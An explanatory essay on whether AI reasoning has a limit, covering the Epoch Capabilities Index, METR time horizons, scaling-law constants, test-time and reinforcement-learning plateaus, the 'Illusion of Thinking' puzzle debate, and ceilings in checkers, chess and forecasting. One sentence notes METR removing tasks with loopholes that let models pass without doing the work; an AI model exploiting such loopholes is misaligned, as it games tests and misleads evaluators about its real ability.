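The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole tests. Epoch AI uses scores from many models and tests to estimate a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. A third number, α, describes how steeply scores on a test rise with capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the expected score is

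1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap. Suppose model A scores 50% on a medium test, B scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one, and C scores 90% on the hard one. With α = 1, a rise from 50% to 90% on a test equals 2.2 points, so C is 4.4 points above A although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score about 99% on the medium test.

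Epoch AI fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum score.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
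| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |

The interval for Opus 4.7 extends 7.6 points above the estimate but only 2.9 below it. One would expect this asymmetry when a model does well on most of the tests, because the results then rule out low abilities more firmly than high ones. The estimates for the two Opus models differ by less than a point, far less than the width of either interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index whose error ranges are better justified and which allows direct comparisons between models.

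*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much precision a nearly solved test loses, using a simplified version of the ECI. A model that scores 50% on the hardest private part of FrontierMath gets an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and one that scores 95% gets 176, give or take 4. The error is about five times larger at 95% because the curve relating score to ECI is about five times flatter at that point. The essay warns against trusting the particular curves, but any S-shaped curve flattens near the top.

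The index can continue past human performance because it infers difficulty from the models' own scores. Human results are needed only to interpret it, and they cover only the lower part of the scale. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about forty exceptional students and specialists, had four and a half hours for 23 questions. The model o4-mini beat the teams' average score but not their combined score. There is no comparable human result for interpreting an ECI of 170.

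A high score also doesn't guarantee good work outside the tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

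P = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model would solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

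METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 3.6 hours for GPT-5, and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours for Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, leaving only five that it had never solved.

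By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, much as a perfect score on the five questions gives no finite estimate of ability. In November, METR published results from a longer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

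For the longest tasks, these figures rely mostly on estimates of how long people take. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

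Equal steps in human time are also not equal steps in difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's tasks with item response theory and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The statistical choices matter more as a test fills up. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one setting, which discourages extreme values in the fit, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran into the same difficulty when it measured Astra without letting the model write out its reasoning. Astra solved nearly everything, so the researchers added invented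 harder items to get a usable curve. Their estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, and its upper end depends partly on what they invented. (Their forecast from data up to April 2026 was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.)

Even with perfect measurements, a time horizon that kept growing would eventually exceed one person's working life. If a 40-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 20 working years after three years and over 200 after four. A team could attempt a 200-year task, but the time it took would depend on how its members divided the work.

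A system can also have a very long horizon without doing much reasoning. Suppose the task is to square a ten-digit number, add 7, keep the last ten digits, and repeat. If each round takes a person five minutes by hand, a thousand rounds take about two working weeks. A simple computer program does them almost instantly, and its chance of success barely falls as the number of rounds grows. Its horizon on this task is practically unlimited, even though it only does arithmetic.

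Critics also doubt that the horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons that others had estimated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and its human testers lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day. But the gap is so large that it is unsafe to treat a one-week horizon as a week of an employee's work.

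### Rating what each question demands

The time a task takes people also can't explain why it is hard. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance on each task.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) rates every question on 18 scales, each for a different kind of demand. Written guidelines describe each scale's levels in terms people can understand and apply to any question. For example, adding up a shopping list written in medieval Latin demands a lot of knowledge but very little mathematics. A system that fails this task but can add up much longer lists in English probably doesn't know enough Latin.

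A system's results on rated questions produce a profile of its abilities. A separate program uses this profile to predict whether the system will solve new questions, including those from unfamiliar tests. The question ratings don't depend on which systems took the test. The ECI instead estimates a test's difficulty from model scores, so new results can change the estimate.

Each demand scale runs from zero to infinity, but whoever writes the rating guidelines has to understand what a question requires. For a question at a very high level, raters might not know how many facts a solver must relate at once. AlphaFold's task, for instance, would be hard to rate because nobody can follow its solutions. Rating errors also affect the estimates of systems' abilities, so guidelines that placed all the hardest questions one level too low would understate the ability of every system that solved them.

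### One ability or several

The ECI gives each model one number, and the demand scales give it 18. Which is better depends partly on whether a model that is strong in one ability tends to be strong in the others. Human abilities largely follow this pattern, and psychologists call the variation they share the general factor.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The findings are compatible, since three separate abilities can still be correlated.

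A general factor among machines may arise because developers have given newer models more computing power, more data and better training all at once. This would raise most scores together even if the underlying abilities were separate. Cars have similarly become faster, safer and more reliable over the past century, so these qualities would be strongly correlated in a sample of cars from every decade, but an engineer could still build a fast car with bad brakes. A better test of whether the abilities are linked would compare models of similar age and size.

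*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and adds several levels of human performance. On agentic tasks, which require a model to act over many steps, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts, and they would pass the top human levels in 2027 and 2028 if the trend continued. These dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution, which shifts the dates by months or years.

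If one factor explained nearly everything, a limit on it would restrict every kind of reasoning, and a single index could in principle show that limit. If there are several factors, one ability could stop improving while the average kept rising, and a single index would not show it.

### What a rising line can show

The best ECI score has risen steadily since late 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The trend shows no sign of leveling off, but this does not prove that ability has no upper limit.

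The inference fails because of how the scale is built. Rearranging the formula from item response theory gives

θ − *b* = ln(P/(1 − P)),

which converts scores between 0 and 100% into abilities that can be any number.

| Score on a fixed test | Ability above the test's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite |

A system that cut its errors tenfold every year would gain about 2.3 points a year forever, while its percentage score approached 100% in ever smaller steps. Hutter's change of scale for chess, which put perfect play at infinity, works in nearly the same way. A straight line on such a scale could therefore mean either that reasoning has no limit or that it is approaching perfection. Hibbard's guessing game also has no highest score, but there a proof shows that a harder opponent always exists, and the ECI and the time horizon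 have no such proof.

The line shows that any limit lies above what the best models have already done. It is weaker evidence about how much models will improve next year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the slope for the whole industry roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from the same advance, large-scale training in reasoning, arriving at different times. If one new method can double the slope, the slope may fall again when that method stops producing large gains.

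### What a limit would look like in the data

Growth towards a limit can look exponential for a long time. Suppose two time horizons start at one hour and grow at the same rate at first, but one keeps doubling while the other follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a limit of 1,000 hours. The two would be hard to tell apart early on.

| Time, in doubling periods | Horizon with no limit | Horizon with a limit of 1,000 hours |
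|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours |
| 7 | 128 hours | 114 hours |
| 9 | 512 hours | 339 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours |

After ten periods the second system is halfway to its limit, but the two horizons differ only by a factor of two. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, so a single measurement that imprecise could not distinguish the two. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it sees no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the limit.

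A levelling-off would be some evidence of a limit, but it can have other causes. Scores on one test can't pass its ceiling, and faulty questions can keep them below it. When METR revised its task set in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

More convincing data would come from questions that are very hard but certainly have answers. A tester can make these by starting with the answer. The tester could have a computer generate a rule of 20, 40 or 60 instructions and apply it to many examples, then ask the solver to predict new cases. The tester would know the rule even if no person could find it. The solver would need enough examples to exclude rival rules, as the puzzle with the reversed rows showed. Open mathematical problems are also hard enough, but nobody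 knows beforehand which of them have proofs that a solver could find.

Suppose systems of quite different designs all solved rules of up to 50 instructions and failed on longer ones. They might still be limited only by computing power. If each added instruction doubled the searching required, a thousand times more computing would add only about ten instructions. Steady gains of that size would suggest that computing power was the constraint. If the systems instead stayed at 50 after two successive thousandfold increases, even with new training methods and plenty of examples, that would suggest a limit that more computing can't raise.

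## What more computing does for machine reasoning

Developers can use more computing to train a language model or to run it each time it answers. Both usually raise its scores on reasoning tests, but the gains shrink as the amount of computing grows. If scores level off below 100%, the cause may be the way the model works, the test, or a limit that no reasoner could get past.

### Layers and written steps

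Nearly all language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from all the text so far and passes its results to the next. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so the model performs the same number of sequential steps for every token, however hard the question. A wider network can do more work in parallel, but work that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer.

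Following a ball hidden under one of five cups is a task of this kind. Suppose the ball starts in position 1, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. The ball ends up in position 5. The order matters, because the same swaps in reverse order would leave the ball in position 3.

A solver can find the ball faster than by following it through every swap. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so the solver can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers in the model stays fixed.

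Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps before it answers. For example, a transformer tracking a ball through a series of swaps can write down the ball's position after each one. On its next pass through the layers, it can read that position and needs to handle only one more swap.

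| Written steps for an input of *n* symbols | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the cups |
| About log *n* | Little more |
| About *n* | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups |
| *n*², *n*³ or any other fixed power | Exactly the tasks that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

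Checking whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places takes at most about *n*² written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log *n* steps would help.

In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A transformer that can write enough tokens can therefore compute anything that any computer can, subject only to the limits that apply to all computers.

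The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and it assumes a slightly modified and idealised transformer. The negative results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. These results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so in practice 100 layers might be enough for any list of swaps a network is likely to be given.

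### The constant in the training-loss formula

For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. They measured progress by the *loss*, a penalty for poor predictions. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, the loss is 1 bit, and at 25% it is 2 bits. The average loss follows the formula c + A/N^α + B/D^β, which Patel used to compare models with people, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches c.

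*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes this constant as the "entropy of natural text", the loss of the best possible predictor. It is above zero because text contains things that nobody could predict. If half of football reports say the coin toss came up heads and half say tails, the best predictor gives heads 50% and has a loss of 1 bit per report. A predictor that gives heads 70% has an average loss of 1.13 bits. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the loss equals the unpredictability of the text (here 1 bit) plus a penalty for wrong probabilities (here 0.13 bits), and better models can reduce only the penalty.

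Experiments measure only the total loss, so researchers estimate its constant part by extending a curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the form L₀ + a/C^b, where C is the computing used in training and L₀ is the constant, the limit that the loss approaches as C grows. Suppose the loss is 3.00, then 2.50 with ten times the computing and 2.25 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, so all further reductions would add up to 0.25, and the limit is 2.00. If the last measurement were 2.27 instead, the same calculation would give a limit of 2.07, so a small error in one measurement can cause a larger error in the estimate.

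By one such estimate, language models have little room left to improve at predicting text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the constant at 0.593 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which means it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of 64%, compared with 66% for a perfect predictor.

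But a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in reasoning. Suppose a book of a million letters contains a hard problem whose answer is a four-digit number. A model that can solve the problem has a total loss about 13 bits lower than one that has to guess, but averaged over the book this is only 0.000013 bits per letter, which is too small to notice.

The estimated constant may also depend on the type of model, though a limit set by the text alone would not. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines the constant as a lower limit for every model, but finds a higher value for diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, than for ordinary ones.

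### Spending more on each answer

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes several ways to use more test-time compute. A model can produce many separate answers, revise one answer repeatedly, or set the length of its own reasoning.

How much a system gains from generating more answers depends on how it chooses among them. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. If a program can check the answers, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 1,000 attempts will almost always include one. Without a checker, the system might choose the most common answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong one. The score then levels off at the share of problems for which the right answer is the most common. Adding a checker would raise that plateau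 without changing the model.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measures the effect of longer reasoning on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Token limit | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Each extra token helps less than the one before. But the DeepSeek model's gain from doubling the token limit fell only slightly, from 8.7 points for the first doubling to 7.3 for the second, while s1's fell more, from 8.6 to 5.3. If the DeepSeek model kept gaining seven points per doubling, it could still get from 54% to 82%, but it would need 16 times as many tokens.

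Scores level off with less computing on easier tests, where models soon have few questions left to get right. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy on two easier mathematics tests stops rising at less than 10¹⁶ operations. On the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy keeps rising well beyond that point.

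Where the plateau falls can also depend on how many questions the test has. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) places it at the largest budget that still brings a statistically significant improvement. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, this was 112,000 tokens. But a real gain of two points would usually be too small to reach significance with 100 questions and would easily reach it with 10,000, so a longer test might have put the plateau at a larger budget.

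### Estimating a plateau in reinforcement learning

Developers also use *reinforcement learning* to train models to reason. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise with this training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and fitted the curve

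R = R₀ + (P − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^s),

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start and C is the computing used. P is the plateau, M is the computing needed for half the total gain, and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs of their method gave plateaus within about 0.02 of each other.

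It is much harder to establish that the scores would never rise above the plateau P, which is 60% here. The formula has a plateau built in, so fitting it will always produce one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line against the logarithm of computing fits the same range about as well, because the flattening usually starts only after most runs have ended. As with the two invented time horizons, we can't tell from the early figures whether the line or the plateau formula is right.

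| GPU-hours | Curve with a plateau | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 9,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 27,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 81,000 | 59% | 70% |

The straight line must eventually fail, since it would otherwise pass 100%, but it could hold well past 60%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that in mathematics, predictions from either formula are reliable up to about twice the computing used to fit it. They are less reliable on coding and planning tasks.

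A better method can raise the plateau. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, and these mismatches had been distorting the training. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the plateau. A larger model had a much higher plateau and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

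When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final method, the plateau barely moved, though the model usually learned less efficiently. For a given model and output length, the plateau may therefore be fairly stable once the main faults are fixed. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the plateau doesn't measure how well the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of problem.

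### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported a more dramatic failure by reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
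- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap places along a line with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made little difference.

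*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the puzzles required very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. One model stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did very well, though in only a few trials.

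The length limit can't explain the main result because, as Lawsen acknowledges, the failures began well below it. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, and no answer was cut off. A model might still have stopped early on its own, but that wouldn't explain illegal moves.

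Lawsen's other main objection, that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, was correct. The models had therefore lost marks on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

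Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because it can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. In the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini failed at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

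### Small errors over many moves

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Even if the model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of finishing the puzzle falls very quickly as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
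| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

This explanation is incomplete because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move was not constant. It made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

Correcting the errors removes the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used small models that don't do extended reasoning. Each request covered one move, and the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

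1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 99%, the chance of getting all the moves right is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that models handle most moves in Checker Jumping easily but get a few wrong more than half the time. When given the strategy and using a vote on each move, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour in every run, but never with 15. Pushkin and Abbé then had it work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined forecasts from neighbouring positions. With these changes, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 15 and 16 checkers of each colour and in 80% of runs with 17, which takes 323 moves. The accuracy of the models Apple tested had already collapsed with four, which takes 24. The difficult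 moves also mostly differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty came from the models, not the puzzle.

Without such help, newer models get further than the ones Apple tested but still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but accuracy fell sharply at the harder levels. Utsho and colleagues argue that this sudden collapse points to shallow shortcuts, because genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies the chances of success for each move, predicts a sharp collapse even for a model that understands the method perfectly and only occasionally makes a mistake. All these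 models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Method, test or reasoning

The collapse in the Tower of Hanoi came from the method, since even small models could finish a far longer version once other software caught their errors. The plateaus in reinforcement learning also came at least partly from the method, because better arithmetic, longer outputs and larger models all raised them. If the estimate of the constant in the loss formula is right, no method can get below it, but the constant measures how unpredictable text is, not how well anything can reason.

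Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score that models reach with each amount of computing used in initial training, and checked whether it changed over time. On four of six tests, the relationship between computing and best score in earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the best scores for the same amount of computing kept rising. A limit on reasoning itself would not move when developers improved their training, so no such limit was holding back the earlier models in mathematics.

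None of this shows that reasoning has no limit, because a plateau that has moved several times could still stop moving. The experiments also cover too narrow a range to reveal a limit. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used about 67 times the computing at which their fits begin, and the longest reasoning in *When More Thinking Hurts* was 32 times as long as the shortest. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 15 years to see whether a level of difficulty stays out of reach through two successive thousandfold increases in computing.

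## Room above human performance in games, forecasting and mathematics

Machines now outperform every person in some fields, so the human level was evidently not the limit there. It is harder to say how much room remains. Computer scientists have worked out the result of perfect play in checkers but can only estimate it in chess. Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, though nobody has measured that limit, and mathematics will always have more problems to solve.

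### Checkers

*Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989.

The result sets a firm ceiling, because nobody, however intelligent, can do better than draw against a player who never makes a mistake. Grayson (2007), in *The next jump in artificial intelligence*, quotes the project's leader, Jonathan Schaeffer, as saying that no living person could win a game against the full program, though a perfect player might draw. The masters still had things to learn, since for 97 years they had thought that white always won from a certain position, and Schaeffer's program Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

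A perfect checkers player can still beat opponents who make mistakes, as most do, and some perfect players may do so more often than others. When several moves preserve the draw, one player may pick any of them, while another may pick the one that sets a trap. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers solved* (2007) warned readers that even if they played perfectly they would have "absolutely no chance of winning", but that is true only against another perfect player.

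### Chess

Nobody has solved chess, and Hutter's perfect player might need nearly all the matter in the accessible universe. Chess players instead compare themselves by Elo rating, which depends on results against other rated players. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the formula. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

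1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%. Apart from its units, this is the curve that testers use in item response theory.

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and the best chess programs are rated about 3500 or more. With a gap of about 620 points, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than three points in 100 games. The gap is approximate because top players and programs rarely play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

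Elo ratings have no built-in maximum, as the chess blog Intermittent Conjecture (2019) points out, although a best possible player exists in theory. Attempts to estimate that player's rating usually start from how often players draw. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak ones do, and the best engines draw even more often. If the trend continued, engines of equal strength would eventually draw every game, and the rating at which this happened might serve as an estimate of the rating of perfect play.

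The estimates vary widely. In *Perfect play*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, one member extended the trend in a straight line to 100% draws at a rating of 4,400. Another thought perfect play was 2,000 to 3,000 points beyond the engines of the time. In a different discussion, *Chess is a Draw*, a member inferred a maximum of only about 3,700 from one set of test results, but had expected well over 4,000 from older charts.

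The method's main weakness is that players can draw often without playing almost perfectly. A post on another chess forum, *the rating of a perfect player*, illustrates this with two pairs of players, each pair separated by 72 rating points.

| Pair | Stronger player wins | Weaker player wins | Draws | Stronger player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak players | 55% | 35% | 10% | 60% |
| Two leading engines | 25% | 5% | 70% | 60% |

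According to the post, chess players rated around 2700 already draw often with each other, although engines beat them nearly every time. A draw between equally strong players may mean only that neither could exploit the other's mistakes.

If perfect chess is a draw, the rating formula also gives a rough upper bound. Suppose a player chooses at random among three sensible moves each turn, one of which is always perfect. In a 40-move game against a perfect opponent, this player makes only perfect moves about once in 10¹⁹ games, and then gets at least half a point. The formula therefore puts the player at most about 7,750 points below perfect play. Carlsen is surely stronger than this player, so perfect play can't rate more than about 10,600. But nobody has tested the formula on probabilities close to that small.

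H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, argues in the forum discussion *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!* that perfect chess might not earn the highest rating, because ratings depend on the pool of opponents. So although the rules of chess fix the best result a player can force, they don't fix a highest rating. Suppose a perfect player that settles for safe draws scores 55% against a pool of fallible engines. Another engine sets traps and scores 60% against the same pool, but never beats the perfect player. The Elo formula rates the perfect player 35 points above the pool and the trap-setter 70 points above it.

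### Forecasting

A forecaster who knows the exact chance of an event will still sometimes be wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow really is 70%, and an ideal forecaster says so. If it rains, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it is 0.7² = 0.49. The expected score is

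0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A bolder forecaster who says 90% will look better on most days, but has an expected score of 0.25. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

As with a language model's loss, improvement can reduce only the second term.

Nobody knows the value of the first term for real questions, partly because it depends on what information a forecaster could have. Outsiders might do no better than 70% on whether a carmaker will deliver a certain number of cars this quarter, while an employee who has seen the figures could be nearly sure. So some of what looks like chance is missing information, and a forecaster who finds that information can go below the apparent limit.

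*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had an average Brier score of 0.081 on one leaderboard, while the model GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). An ideal forecaster would also score about 0.081 on events with a true probability of 9%. The superforecasters therefore had no room to improve if the questions were like that, but could have avoided most of their error if the questions were much more predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

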